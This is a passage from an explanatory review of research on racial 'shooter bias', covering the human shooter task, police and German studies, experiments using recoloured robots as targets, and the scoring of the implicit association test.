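The target's race can affect the decision in two ways. The player may start closer to the "shoot" boundary when the target is Black, and so be readier to shoot whatever the object is. Or the evidence may drift more toward "shoot" for a Black target, so that the same object looks more like a gun.

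A simplified example with invented numbers and no noise shows how the model can distinguish a head start from a higher drift rate. Suppose the evidence has to cover 100 units to reach "shoot" and gains 0.4 units per millisecond, which takes 250 milliseconds. A head start of 4 units cuts this to 240, and so does raising the drift rate to about 0.417. But if a picture is harder to read and evidence arrives at half the speed, the head start saves 20 milliseconds, while the same addition to the drift rate saves about 38. Given enough trials, the distribution of response times shows which explanation fits better.

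The man and the object appear together, so his race can give the player a head start only if the player registers it before recognising the object. Players have time to do this because the object takes up roughly 0.2 per cent of the picture and is slow to find. On the University of Colorado Boulder's *Police Officer's Dilemma* page, the researchers report that players' brain activity distinguishes Black from White targets about 230 milliseconds after they appear, long before most players press a key. Players whose brain activity distinguished more strongly between Black and White targets also showed more bias.

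The model's main practical drawback is that it needs a lot of data. Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020), in *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, fitted the model to data from an experiment with about 12 trials per type of target in each condition. They learned nothing new from it because the estimates from so few trials were imprecise.

### Stereotypes, visible objects and the mix of targets

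Correll and colleagues attribute the interaction to a stereotype that associates Black men with danger. They compare it to the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green because they cannot help reading the word. Players likewise cannot help noticing race, and the associated idea of danger makes it easier to shoot and harder to hold fire.

In a third experiment, with 45 students, shooter bias was larger in those who thought American culture portrays Black people as violent (correlation 0.37). It was unrelated to whether they believed this themselves or to their scores on prejudice questionnaires. A fourth experiment, in Denver malls and bus stations, found equal bias in 25 Black and 21 White adults. Both results suggest that knowing a stereotype is enough to produce the bias. But a correlation of 0.37 among 45 people is very uncertain,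 and the students may have concealed their prejudice on the questionnaires, which could hide a link between prejudice and shooter bias.

Experiments that change what comes to players' minds are better evidence. Correll, Park and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of stereotypes on decisions to shoot*, had 70 students read a newspaper report of armed robberies before playing. The reports were identical except that the robbers were Black in one version and White in the other. Students who read about Black robbers set a threshold of −0.22 for Black targets and 0.05 for White ones. Students who read about White robbers set thresholds of −0.19 and −0.12, a difference that could be chance. Both groups saw the same kinds of pictures, so the pictures cannot explain the difference in bias. The story about White robbers reduced the bias by making players readier to shoot White men, and it left their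 threshold for Black men almost unchanged. It had no effect on bias in reaction times.

The proportion of armed men in each group also matters. In the standard game it is half. In a second experiment, Correll and colleagues gave some of the 92 players a game in which 20 of the 32 Black men and 12 of the 32 White men were armed, so race helped predict who had a gun. For other players the proportions were reversed or equal. Everyone then played the standard game.

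| First game | Bias in the second, standard game |
|---|---|
| More Black men armed | 31 ms |
| Equal proportions | 20 ms |
| More White men armed | 13 ms |

Players had carried over what they learned in the first game, though they correctly reported that race and guns were unrelated in the second. In a further experiment, players whose first game had more armed Black men also associated Black names more strongly with words about danger. So even a brief run of trials can create or strengthen an association, and a researcher who gets the proportions wrong can produce a bias that players did not already have. In *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias*, a student thesis, racial bias also generally grew as guns became rarer overall, even as players shot fewer unarmed men.

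A third source of the interaction is how easy the object is to see. In the 630-millisecond experiment, more than 90 per cent of players shot one particular unarmed Black man, and more than a third made the wrong choice on each of five other pictures. One man had a stripe in his shorts that could be mistaken for a gun. Correll and colleagues left these six pictures out of their main analysis. With them included, players did not shoot unarmed Black men significantly more often than unarmed White men.

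If every object is harder to see in a Black man's hand, players slow down for armed and unarmed Black men alike, and the delay cancels out of the score. Visibility does distort the score if guns are easier to see on one group and harmless objects on the other, or if only the guns differ. Correll and colleagues used both silver and black objects in each category, which guards against a simple clash between skin and object colour, but visibility could still differ because the two groups were different men in different photographs.

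Later results suggest that the pictures are not equally easy to judge. *Pulling away from the trigger* (2024) describes an experiment with 521 American adults and a 630-millisecond time limit. Players set a lower threshold for shooting Black targets (−0.04 against 0.03), but they were also better at telling armed from unarmed men when the men were Black (a d′ of 2.22 against 1.99). They shot 87 per cent of armed Black men and 83 per cent of armed White men, and they shot unarmed men of both races about equally often. Reaction times for Black and White targets differed by only about 2 milliseconds for armed men and 5 for unarmed men. Players may have been more accurate with Black targets because they looked harder at a Black man's hands, or because the guns are clearer in the photographs of Black men. Only the first explanation involves the players' attitudes.

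### What 42 studies add up to

Mekawi and Bresin (2015), in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?*, pooled 42 studies and compared five measures of shooter bias, three of which showed bias. The effects are differences between Black and White targets in standard deviations, so they can be compared across studies.

| Measure | Difference (95% interval) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
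| Speed, armed targets | −0.13 (−0.19 to −0.06) | quicker to shoot Black men |
| Speed, unarmed targets | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.18) | slower to spare Black men |
| Threshold | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | readier to shoot Black men |

The other two measures, false alarms (shooting unarmed men) and sensitivity, showed no clear overall difference between Black and White targets. Players are somewhat faster and readier to shoot Black men in general, but laboratory studies do not reliably show the error that prompted this research, which is shooting unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men.

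The pooled effects are small. In the first 2002 experiment, the 10-millisecond gap for armed men was about 0.24 standard deviations and the 11-millisecond gap for unarmed men was about 0.29. Both are roughly twice the pooled averages, as often happens with the first study of an effect. The interval for the threshold effect barely excludes zero, so it is the least certain of the three.

Mekawi and Bresin also looked for conditions that change the size of the bias. In American states with permissive gun laws, players shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men and set a lower threshold for shooting Black men. According to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, Mekawi and Bresin speculate that people in these states are more willing to use guns against criminals, whom they imagine to be from minorities. But these states also differ from others in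 many other ways, including politics, crime rates and gun ownership, and we can't tell by comparing studies whether the laws or something else explains the result. The bias was only weakly related to whether players endorsed stereotypes. Its link to their knowledge of cultural stereotypes was also very small, so the 0.37 from Correll's 45 students looks like an overestimate.

### Police officers

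Most players in these studies have been students or members of the public. Correll, Park and colleagues (2007), in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, tested 124 Denver police officers, 113 officers from 14 states who were attending a training seminar, and 127 Denver civilians recruited at driving licence offices.

| Group | Reaction-time score | Threshold, Black targets | Threshold, White targets |
|---|---|---|---|
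| Officers from 14 states | 21 ms | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Denver officers | 28 ms | −0.032 | 0.006 |
| Denver civilians | 24 ms | −0.087 | −0.026 |

Officers were faster than civilians and better at telling guns from harmless objects, but their bias in speed was about as large. Their threshold for shooting depended less on the target's race. The racial gap in thresholds was significant for the civilians, fell just short of significance for the Denver officers (p = 0.07), and was almost absent for the officers from 14 states. Correll and colleagues conclude that the stereotype slows officers' responses to unarmed Black men about as much as civilians', but that training keeps it from affecting the officers' final decision.

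The finding about speed is more secure than the one about thresholds. To show that officers are less biased than civilians, researchers have to show that the gap between thresholds for Black and white men differs between the groups, and a direct test across the three groups found no significant difference (p = 0.16). When Correll and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 630-millisecond time limit, 45 civilians again had a lower threshold for Black men and 31 officers did not. The difference between the groups came close to significance (p = 0.059). Together, the two experiments make it likely, but not certain, that officers' errors are less biased than civilians'.

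Among the officers from 14 states, bias in speed was larger for those who served in bigger cities (a correlation of 0.31) and in areas with more violent crime (0.20). Correll and colleagues suggest that policing these areas strengthens the association between Black people and danger. Threshold bias showed no matching increase. Officers with more training in mock building searches, where actors fire painful but non-lethal ammunition, were better at spotting guns. Classroom teaching, the firing range and video training made no detectable difference. However, officers who are already good at the task may seek out more of the realistic training.

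Other studies of officers have had mixed results. In *The World Is Not Black and White*, Sadler, Correll and colleagues included targets from more than two ethnic groups and found anti-Black bias in the response times of both students and police officers. In a 2013 study by Jessica Sim and colleagues, officers from special units set a lower threshold for shooting Black targets than patrol officers and civilians did. Two other teams found no bias or a bias in favour of Black suspects. Many of the samples were small, and some researchers used different equipment, including simulators, which raise separate questions about real behaviour.

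### Practice and distraction

If training explains the officers' thresholds, students who practise should come to resemble officers. In another experiment in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, 58 students played the game twice on one day and twice again 48 hours later. On both days, their thresholds differed by race in the first round but not in the second, so the effect of the first day's practice, roughly half an hour of play, didn't last. The bias in reaction times didn't change.

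Singh and colleagues asked how practice reduces the bias. If practice makes the right response automatic, a distraction should do little harm, but if it teaches players to concentrate, a distraction should bring the bias back. They gave some students 116 practice trials and others 16. Everyone then played with a 630-millisecond time limit while a voice read out numbers. Players ignored the voice in the easiest condition, and in the hardest they said whether each number was higher or lower than the one before. After exclusions, 122 students remained.

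With no second task, the practised students set nearly equal thresholds, −0.03 for Black men and −0.02 for White men, while the novices set −0.25 and 0.09. With the hardest task, the practised students' thresholds were −0.06 and 0.17, a gap at least as large as the novices'. The practised students still recognised guns slightly better than the novices. Singh and colleagues conclude that practice reduces the bias partly by teaching players to make an effort, which players can do only when nothing else occupies their attention. The researchers point out that officers often decide whether to shoot when tired or afraid.

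Novices, by contrast, showed less bias when distracted. Their gap shrank from 0.34 to 0.17, though the change was not statistically significant. Perhaps they were too busy to notice race. A player's score can therefore depend on how much they have practised and how distracted they are.

### Arab targets in Germany

Almost all of these studies took place in the United States. One exception is *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, for which Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2022) ran the task at a police academy in Hamburg, with Arab and White men as targets. They made the Arab targets by altering the skin tone and replacing the heads in Correll's photographs of Black men.

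In Stelter and colleagues' first experiment, 230 police students and 100 civilians played with a 630-millisecond limit. Neither group showed bias in speed, errors or threshold, although both rated Muslim men as more threatening than German men on a questionnaire. The short deadline may have made the game too hard, as civilians made errors on 35 per cent of trials and police students on 30 per cent. A programming mistake had also given players unequal numbers of armed and unarmed men from each ethnic group. In the second experiment, the researchers allowed 850 milliseconds and used only the pictures that looked most typically Arab or White. The 134 police students and 156 civilians both showed bias in speed, errors and threshold, and the results were much the same for 191 civilians who played online. Because the researchers changed both the deadline and the pictures, they can't tell which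 change made the difference.

The bias appeared mostly in responses to armed men. Players were faster, more accurate and more willing to shoot when an armed man looked Arab, as would be expected of people who associate Arabs with danger. But players in the first experiment were also better at telling guns from harmless objects when the men were Arab, as American players in 2024 were when the men were Black. The pictures of Arab men used the bodies, and so presumably the poses and guns, from Correll's photographs of Black men. If guns are easier to see in those photographs, they would account for part of the bias in both countries. Researchers could check this by putting Black, Arab and White heads on the same bodies, with matching skin. The check is simpler with robots because researchers can recolour one photograph.

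Stelter and colleagues also tested whether differences between people predicted shooter bias. Their questionnaires covered contact with Muslims, stereotypes, attitudes and preference for social hierarchy. They measured stable differences between people, but none of these was related to shooter bias in any of the experiments. Either the bias has little to do with what people are willing to say about a group, or one person's score on the task is too unreliable to correlate with anything.

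## The shooter task with robots as targets

Researchers can recolour a single photograph of a robot to avoid the visual differences between photographs of different men. Christoph Bartneck's group at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand ran the shooter task this way and published the results in two papers, in 2018 and 2019.

### Robots among the original photographs

Bartneck and colleagues had players take the part of a police officer in a game that showed both men and robots. Half the pictures were Correll's photographs of Black and White men. The other half showed the robot Nao, its shell recoloured to match the skin of an African or a Caucasian woman in a professional photograph. The study had 163 participants (World Economic Forum, 2019), all from the United States, who took part online.

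Bartneck told Ackerman that the team had no clear prediction before the results were in. If bias carried over to robots, players would show the usual differences in speed and would also be more accurate with white robots. Bartneck reported that players shot armed black targets faster than armed white ones and were slower to spare unarmed black targets, whether the targets were robots or men. Addison and colleagues add that the bias appeared regardless of the player's race.

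The team also asked a separate group of people a single question, what race the robots had. These people had not just played a shooting game with Black and White men in it. The Next Web's *Scientists determine ‘shooter bias’ extends to black robots* (2018) reports that 11.3 per cent of them chose "Does not apply" for the black robot and 7.5 per cent for the white one, although that option came first in the list. Using a separate group removes the influence of the game, but not the influence of offering people a list of races.

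The pale robot in these pictures was skin-coloured, whereas Nao's usual shell is white plastic. Bartneck told Ackerman that the team used human skin tones, rather than comparing white and black materials, to stay close to the original task. He nevertheless said the research suggested that outsiders easily identify the white machines engineers build as White. The experiment doesn't show this, because people who see a skin-toned robot as White may not see a glossy white plastic one that way.

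The size of the bias toward robots is also hard to compare with that of the bias toward men. The men wore clothes, so only their faces and hands showed their skin colour, while the robot's whole body showed its colour. Bartneck also mentions that the robots cast shadows, unlike the men in the original photographs, and that the team showed Nao in too few postures.

Miller (2019), in *Humans Hold Racial Bias Against Robots*, quotes Bartneck as saying, "The bias against black robots is a result of bias against African-Americans." This is bias transfer in the strong sense. Group averages can show that the two biases go in the same direction, but they cannot test whether one causes the other. Each player responded to both men and robots, so researchers could check whether players with more of one bias also had more of the other. A strong correlation would support Bartneck's explanation, though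 unreliable scores could hide a real correlation.

### Did players shoot more black robots?

Several news outlets reported a different finding. The Next Web wrote that people were more likely to shoot the black robots than the white ones. TheBlaze's *Humans are biased against robots of color* reported that the black robots were twice as likely to be shot.

A bias in speed does not imply extra shootings, because a player could shoot every armed robot and spare every unarmed one, yet still be slower to spare the dark ones. In their abstract, Bartneck and colleagues base their finding of a shooter bias on "reaction-time based measures", and Bartneck's account to Ackerman also concerns speed. The university's announcement, in Scoop's *Robots and racism research*, refers to automatic biases toward darker robots.

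The accuracy figures that Addison and colleagues published for a later game with the same robot pictures do not support the press account. Players responded correctly to about 93 per cent of unarmed black robots and 92.5 per cent of unarmed white ones. Even if every mistake was a shot, they would have shot about 7 per cent of the unarmed robots of each colour.

Players are very unlikely to shoot black robots twice as often as white ones in a game where half the robots have guns. In the later game, players shot about half the black robots, since they shot nearly all the armed ones and few of the others. To shoot white robots half as often, they would have had to spare nearly half of the armed white robots.

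### Race questions before the game

Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard raised a more serious objection in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*. Before the game, the 2018 participants had answered survey questions about their attitudes toward Black and White Americans and about stereotypes of them. The paper called this a classic case of stereotype priming. Bartneck told Ackerman that race never came up as the topic during the main part of the study, which may be true of the game, but the survey came before it. The game's photographs of Black and White men could also have suggested that the robots' colours stood for races.

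Priming could produce the result in two ways. The survey might bring the stereotype of Black men as dangerous to mind, which would strengthen any bias. Correll's experiment with newspaper reports of robberies is some evidence against this, because the reports changed players' thresholds but not their bias in speed, and the robot bias appeared in speed. The survey might also lead players to see the robots as having a race at all. The newspaper experiment provides little evidence on this possibility, because players see a man's race without prompting.

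Ogunyale and colleagues supported their objection with their experiment on emotional gestures. In their videos, a Darwin-Mini robot 27 centimetres tall conveyed happiness by spreading its arms and swaying, or by clapping. It conveyed anger by pounding a fist into its other hand, or by waving its arms rapidly. For each video, viewers chose an emotion from a list and rated its intensity from 1 to 5. Of these viewers, 98 saw a white robot and 100 others saw a black one.

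| | Black robot | White robot |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised "angry" gestures | 64% | 59% |
| Recognised "happy" gestures | 51% | 50% |
| Average intensity, angry | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| Average intensity, happy | 3.90 | 3.89 |

None of the differences in intensity was statistically significant, but the largest fits the stereotype of angry Black people. Viewers rated the black robot's anger 0.16 points higher, about 0.2 standard deviations (p = 0.10). The pooled differences between Black and White men in the shooter task are no larger than that. Because the experiment couldn't distinguish a gap of this size from chance, it can't show that people ignore a robot's colour.

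Even a precise null result would not have shown that priming caused the shooter result. Viewers judged emotions without time pressure, while the shooter task times quick decisions, and according to some theories, bias appears only in fast responses. Each viewer also saw a robot of only one colour, while players in the game saw both colours in quick alternation, which makes the difference easy to notice.

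Every participant in Ogunyale and colleagues' experiment was unprimed, so the experiment could not measure the effect of priming. Measuring it would require asking only some participants the race questions, then running the same task with both groups. Ogunyale and colleagues list this comparison as future work.

Their participants may also have been primed, since they all stated their ethnicity before watching the videos. Ogunyale and colleagues cite research in which reminding women that they were women changed their attitudes toward mathematics, so asking people about their own ethnicity could prime them too.

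### A game with robots only

Addison and colleagues answered the objection in 2019 by removing the survey and the human photographs from the game. They recruited 113 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and analysed the 106 who answered at least 80 per cent correctly. Of these, 84 were White and 9 were Black.

The players saw the recoloured Nao robots from 2018 holding a gun, a remote control, a candy bar or a soda can, against 16 different backgrounds. After 20 practice trials, they played two rounds of 64 trials, with the usual empty scenes and a time limit of 850 milliseconds. They earned a bonus if they were among the fastest and most accurate. They were asked only after the game what race, if any, they saw in each robot.

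The bias appeared again, as an interaction between the robot's colour and the object it held (F(1, 105) = 7.43, p = 0.008). There was no interaction in accuracy (p = 0.74). These are the average reaction times in milliseconds:

| | Black robot | White robot | Black minus White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed, first round | 581 | 582 | −1 |
| Armed, second round | 581 | 580 | +1 |
| Unarmed, first round | 638 | 633 | +5 |
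| Unarmed, second round | 627 | 619 | +8 |

Players took 5 to 8 milliseconds longer to spare an unarmed black robot than an unarmed white one. Colour made no significant difference for armed robots (p = 0.89). Bartneck had reported in 2018 that players also shot armed black robots faster than armed white ones, so the robots-only game reproduced half of the earlier pattern. Perhaps the faster shooting depended on the survey or on the photographs of Black men. The mismatch may also be due to a chance result in one of the two experiments.

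Addison and colleagues conclude that priming did not influence the shooter bias. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the bias can appear without the survey and the human pictures. They did not run a primed group alongside the unprimed one, so they can't say whether the survey made the bias larger. The unprimed players also filled in a form before the game that asked for their race.

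They split the game into two rounds to test whether tiredness affected the bias, because people rely more on stereotypes when mentally tired. The bias was about the same in both rounds (p = 0.99). But players became faster and more accurate in the second round, so they were probably improving with practice rather than getting tired. The result is therefore better evidence that the average bias is steady within a session than that tiredness has no effect on it.

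### How large the bias is

The shooter score in the table is 6 milliseconds in the first round and 7 in the second, or about 6.5 on average. In Correll's first experiment, which used human targets, the score was 21 milliseconds.

The published F value also shows how much the score varied between players. In a comparison with two colours and two kinds of object, where every player sees every combination,

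F = n × d², so d = √(7.43 / 106) ≈ 0.26

where n is the number of players and d is the average score divided by the standard deviation of the players' scores. If the average is 6.5 milliseconds, that standard deviation is about 25. The test used logarithms of the reaction times, so these figures in milliseconds are approximate.

If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.26 means that about 60 per cent of players would have a positive score and 40 per cent a negative one. Much of the spread is noise from individual key presses, so this split doesn't mean that 40 per cent of players favour black robots, and one game reveals little about a particular player. The average is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 11 milliseconds.

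Dividing the delay for unarmed robots by the standard deviation of players' overall speed, about 54 milliseconds, gives an effect size of 0.12. The pooled figure for unarmed men in Mekawi and Bresin's review was 0.11, so the delay in sparing a dark robot is roughly as large as the delay in sparing a Black man. In the same review, players also shot armed Black men faster, an effect just as large, but there was no equivalent effect in the robots-only game.

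### What race the players saw

After the game, 86 per cent of the players assigned a race to the robots. Most called the white Nao White (65 per cent), and the next most common answer was Asian (9.7 per cent). They agreed less about the black Nao, which 47 per cent called Black, 21 per cent Latino and 8 per cent Indian.

So fewer than half of the players saw the robot as belonging to the group whose stereotype is supposed to explain the delay. If only those players were biased, their average score would have to be about 14 milliseconds to produce an average of 6.5 across all players. An easy test is to compare the players who called the black robot Black with those who gave another answer. If the players who saw no race in the robot were just as slow to spare it, race would be a poor explanation for the delay. Addison and colleagues recommend splitting the results by perceived group in future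 work with brown robots, but they do not report such a split for the black robot.

Such a check would have a weakness, because players answered after 128 rounds of shooting at robots in two skin colours. A player who had hesitated over the dark robots might have noticed the hesitation and chosen a label to match.

### The brown robot

Addison and colleagues' second experiment added brown robots to the black and white ones and used three robot models. The researchers expected people to see InMoov as the most human-like, followed by Nao and then Robosapien. Each player saw only one model, in all three colours, and the researchers analysed data from 312 players.

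Addison and colleagues found no significant interaction between colour and object in reaction time (p = 0.073) or in accuracy (p = 0.62). The interaction was also not significant for the players who saw Nao (p = 0.70), the robot that had produced the bias before. They wrote that the new colour had removed the shooter bias entirely and suggested that a greater variety of robots might reduce racial bias toward them. Scientific American repeated in 2026 that the bias had disappeared.

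The published averages are less tidy. A positive score below means a bias against black robots compared with white ones.

| Robot | Armed, Black minus White | Unarmed, Black minus White | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InMoov | +10 ms | 0 ms | −10 ms |
| Nao | −1 ms | −3 ms | −2 ms |
| Robosapien | +2 ms | +9 ms | +7 ms |

The average score across the three models is about −2 milliseconds, but the models differ. In a footnote, Addison and colleagues report a significant three-way interaction between colour, object and model in both reaction time (p = 0.004) and accuracy (p = 0.006). Players took longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed black Robosapien than an unarmed white or brown one (both p < 0.001).

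That 9-millisecond delay between the black and the white Robosapien is as large as any in the robots-only game, and it appeared even though brown robots were present. The paper's conclusion that the bias disappeared "no matter which robot type was encountered" therefore conflicts with its own footnote. A near-zero average is misleading when one model shows a bias and another shows something like the opposite.

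The p-value of 0.073 comes from a test of whether any of the three colours differs from the others. Players were on average 50 milliseconds slower to respond to unarmed than to armed black robots, 52 milliseconds slower for white robots and 46 for brown. Black and white robots hardly differ, and the brown robots account for most of the variation, so the result does not come close to showing the usual bias.

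A fair test of the claim about diversity compares the players who saw Nao in each experiment. Each player responded to 32 pictures of each type, such as unarmed black robots, in the robots-only game, but to only 10 of each type in the game with brown robots. Fewer trials make each player's score noisier, by a factor of about 1.8 if all the noise comes from individual key presses. The published figures fit this, implying that scores had a standard deviation of roughly 25 milliseconds in the first experiment and 42 in the second.

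About 100 players saw Nao in the second experiment. Their scores were so noisy that an unchanged bias of 6.5 milliseconds would have reached significance only about one time in three. We should therefore expect a null result for Nao quite often, even if the brown robots had no effect on the bias.

Addison and colleagues concluded that the brown robots had removed the bias because the result was significant in one experiment but not in the other. They did not test whether the two results differed. A rough test using the published figures gives a reduction in Nao's score of about 8 milliseconds in the second experiment, with a 95 per cent interval from about −1 to 18. The data suggest a smaller bias in the three-colour game but are also compatible with no change.

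Even if the drop is real, the brown robot may not have caused it. After ruling out priming and the length of the game, Addison and colleagues call the brown robot the only major difference between the experiments. But they also took new photographs, used 5 backgrounds instead of 16, and recruited different players, whose average age was 29 instead of 38. Any of these changes could affect a difference of a few milliseconds.

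If brown robots reduce the bias, they may do it by changing what race people see in the black robot. In the second experiment, only 28 per cent of players called the black Nao Black, down from 47 per cent, and 22 per cent called it Latino. Players most often called the brown Nao Latino (29 per cent), and 11 per cent called it Black. A quarter of players assigned no race to the robots, compared with 14 per cent in the robots-only game. If only the players who see a Black robot are biased, by 14 milliseconds each, then with 28 per cent seeing one, the average bias would fall to about 4 milliseconds without any change in prejudice.

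Evidence from human targets also suggests that variety among targets is not enough to remove bias. When Sadler and colleagues included Latino and Asian men in the shooter task, the bias against Black men remained. Robots may differ from people in this respect, though, because their race is much less certain.

A direct test would randomly assign players to a game with two colours of robot or one with three, with the same photographs and 32 trials of each type. The test would need about 230 players in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a 6.5-millisecond bias had disappeared completely. If the brown robot only halved the bias, the test would need about four times as many.

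### How human the robots looked

Addison and colleagues expected more bias toward robots that look more human, because they resemble the people players hold stereotypes about. After the game, players rated the three robot models on five standard questions about human-likeness. The ratings did not differ significantly between models (p = 0.11), so the experiment could not test the idea.

Players showed a clear bias with only one model, Robosapien, which the researchers had expected people to see as the most machine-like. This counts against the view that bias depends on seeing a person in the robot, but not strongly, because the players did not share the researchers' ranking and Addison and colleagues asked about race only with pictures of Nao. Nobody knows whether players saw the black Robosapien as Black, or as having any race.

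Players responded to Robosapien about 24 milliseconds faster than to Nao on average, regardless of the robot's colour or the object it held, a difference nearly four times as large as the bias in the robots-only game. It could come from the robots' shapes, the way each one holds an object or how clearly the object stands out in the photograph.

### Dark shells and hard-to-see objects

Even when the dark and pale robots are recoloured versions of one photograph, their colour alone could produce a bias, because a dark remote control may be harder to recognise in front of a dark robot than in front of a pale one. This difficulty could be greater with robots than with men, because a man's clothes are often behind the object, while Nao's coloured shell covers its whole body.

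If a dark shell slows every response to black robots equally, it leaves the score unchanged but can affect whether the bias appears for armed or unarmed robots. Suppose a stereotype makes players 3 milliseconds faster to shoot an armed black robot and 3 milliseconds slower to spare an unarmed one, and the dark shell adds 3 milliseconds to both responses. The difference between black and white robots is then zero when they are armed and 6 milliseconds when they are unarmed, almost exactly what Addison and colleagues found with the robots-only game.

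But a purely visual effect could give the same figures. Suppose players hold no stereotype about the robots, and the dark shell only makes harmless objects harder to recognise, which slows players by 6 milliseconds. This could happen if a gun's barrel sticks out beyond the robot's body while a candy bar or remote control is mostly inside the hand. It could also happen because players can shoot as soon as something looks like a gun but have to inspect the object more carefully before deciding that it isn't one. We can't tell which account is right from the reaction times in the robots-only game.

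A diffusion model would not help much either. In *Stereotypic Vision*, Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues fitted one to the task with human targets. They found that players took in information about a gun quickly when a Black man held it, and about a harmless object quickly when a White man held it. They interpret this as the stereotype helping players to make sense of an unclear object. With robots, a harmless object that is hard to see against a dark shell would also slow the build-up of evidence, so the model would show a lower drift rate for unarmed black robots whether the cause was a stereotype or poor visibility.

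Some results count against the visual account. Players made no more mistakes with unarmed black robots than with unarmed white ones, although people usually make more errors with things that are hard to see. If dark shells hide harmless objects, they should also do so whether or not the game includes brown robots, but in the second experiment, which included them, players were not slower with the unarmed black Nao than with the white one (612 against 615 milliseconds). The black Robosapien did cause a delay, but the brown version was no slower than the white (583 against 586), though a shell of intermediate darkness should have caused an intermediate delay. These results are not decisive, because 850 milliseconds is long enough for most players to overcome a slight visual difficulty, and because the second experiment used new photographs in which the objects may have been clearer.

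### Robots in colours no human has

Addison and colleagues suggest running the game with robots in non-human colours such as blue, green and red, or in true black and white. A blue robot should not remind anyone of a human group, though Sparrow leaves open whether people might also assign a race to blue or yellow robots.

Because the objection concerns how dark the robot is, the useful comparison is between a dark blue and a pale blue robot that match the black and the white robot in lightness. Adding a blue and a green robot without matching their lightness this way would not answer the objection. Even with matched robots, a delay for the dark blue one could occur because the object is harder to see or because players associate any dark thing with danger, apart from race. Researchers could separate these causes by also varying the objects' colour. Pale objects stand out against a dark shell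 and blend into a pale one, so a visual delay should reverse when all the objects are pale.

| Explanation for the slower response | Dark blue robot compared with pale blue | All objects pale |
|---|---|---|
| Players associate the black robot with Black people | No delay | Delay for the black robot remains |
| Dark shells make dark objects hard to see | Delay | Delay moves to the white robot |
| Players associate any dark thing with danger | Delay | Delay for the black robot remains |

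The third explanation would still matter to designers, because users would respond worse to dark robots whatever the reason. But this would not be bias transfer, because it would not come from people's attitudes toward a human group.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. He and colleagues offered participants silver and teal robots, but their choices show which colours people prefer when they have time to think. The participants didn't have to identify an object under time pressure.

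### Have other researchers repeated the experiments?

No laboratory outside Bartneck and his collaborators seems to have published a replication of the shooter task with robots. This is a serious gap because the effect is about 6 milliseconds, and it appeared in two experiments by overlapping teams but did not clearly reappear in their next one. All the players were Americans recruited online, so it is also unknown whether the bias occurs in other countries or with a physical robot in the room.

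In the abstract of his talk *Robots and Racism Revisited*, Bartneck promises "new insights" from the shooter task but gives no data. The talk is probably the one at a Western Sydney University workshop that he posted on his website in November 2018. In July of that year he had told Ackerman that the group was running a study with several shades of brown and with robots that varied in how human they looked. The new insights are therefore more likely to be early results from the 2019 paper than evidence from another experiment.

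Bartneck blames the shortage of follow-up work partly on how the robotics community received the 2018 paper. The conference's nine reviewers wrote about 6,000 words of comments on a 5,000-word paper. He says they never doubted the method or the statistics and argued mainly about language. Some objected to the words "Caucasian" and "color", and the authors had to write "melanation" for how dark a robot was. The organisers also turned down his proposal for a panel discussion at the conference. He told Ackerman that such treatment discourages others from studying the question. Later in 2018, Ogunyale and colleagues criticised the method, and their criticism led directly to the robots-only experiment.

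## The implicit association test with robots and AI as targets

The shooter task needs a target that can hold a gun, which rules out voice assistants, chatbots and most of the robots people are likely to meet. The IAT needs only two categories that people can sort, so researchers can use it with almost any agent. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the test in 1998 with the names of flowers and insects. People sorted faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than when the pairings were reversed. The reasoning is that people find it easier to sort two things with the same key when they already associate them.

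### Seven blocks and two keys

In the usual robot version, people sort pictures as human or robot and words as pleasant or unpleasant, using one key for each hand. The test has seven blocks.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | human | robot |
| 2 | 20 | pleasant | unpleasant |
| 3 | 20 | human or pleasant | robot or unpleasant |
| 4 | 40 | human or pleasant | robot or unpleasant |
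| 5 | 20 | robot | human |
| 6 | 20 | robot or pleasant | human or unpleasant |
| 7 | 40 | robot or pleasant | human or unpleasant |

People learn the keys in blocks 1, 2 and 5. The score comes from comparing blocks 3 and 4, where humans share a key with pleasant words, to blocks 6 and 7, where robots share a key with pleasant words. People tend to do better with whichever pairing they learn first, so researchers usually give half the participants the robot-pleasant pairing first.

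### From key presses to a D score

Greenwald, Brian Nosek and Mahzarin Banaji published the current five-step scoring method in 2003, after trying several alternatives on large sets of data from online IATs. Vasudevan (2008), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes Toward Robots*, reports that the three got a better measure by keeping the practice trials in the combined blocks and the response times for wrong answers, both of which researchers used to throw away.

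1. Drop any response slower than 10 seconds.
2. Drop any person who answered more than 10 per cent of trials in under 300 milliseconds, which is too fast to have looked at the picture or word.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of all the response times in blocks 3 and 6 together, and of all those in blocks 4 and 7 together.
4. Replace the time for each wrong answer with the average time for correct answers in that block plus a penalty of 600 milliseconds.
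5. Subtract the average for block 3 from the average for block 6, and the average for block 4 from that for block 7. Divide each difference by its standard deviation and average the two results.

Written as a formula,

D = ½ × [(M₆ − M₃) / S₃₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / S₄₇]

where M is a block's average time after the penalty and S is a standard deviation from step 3. Some programs make people correct each mistake before they can go on, and count the whole time up to the correct key press. This builds the penalty into the response time.

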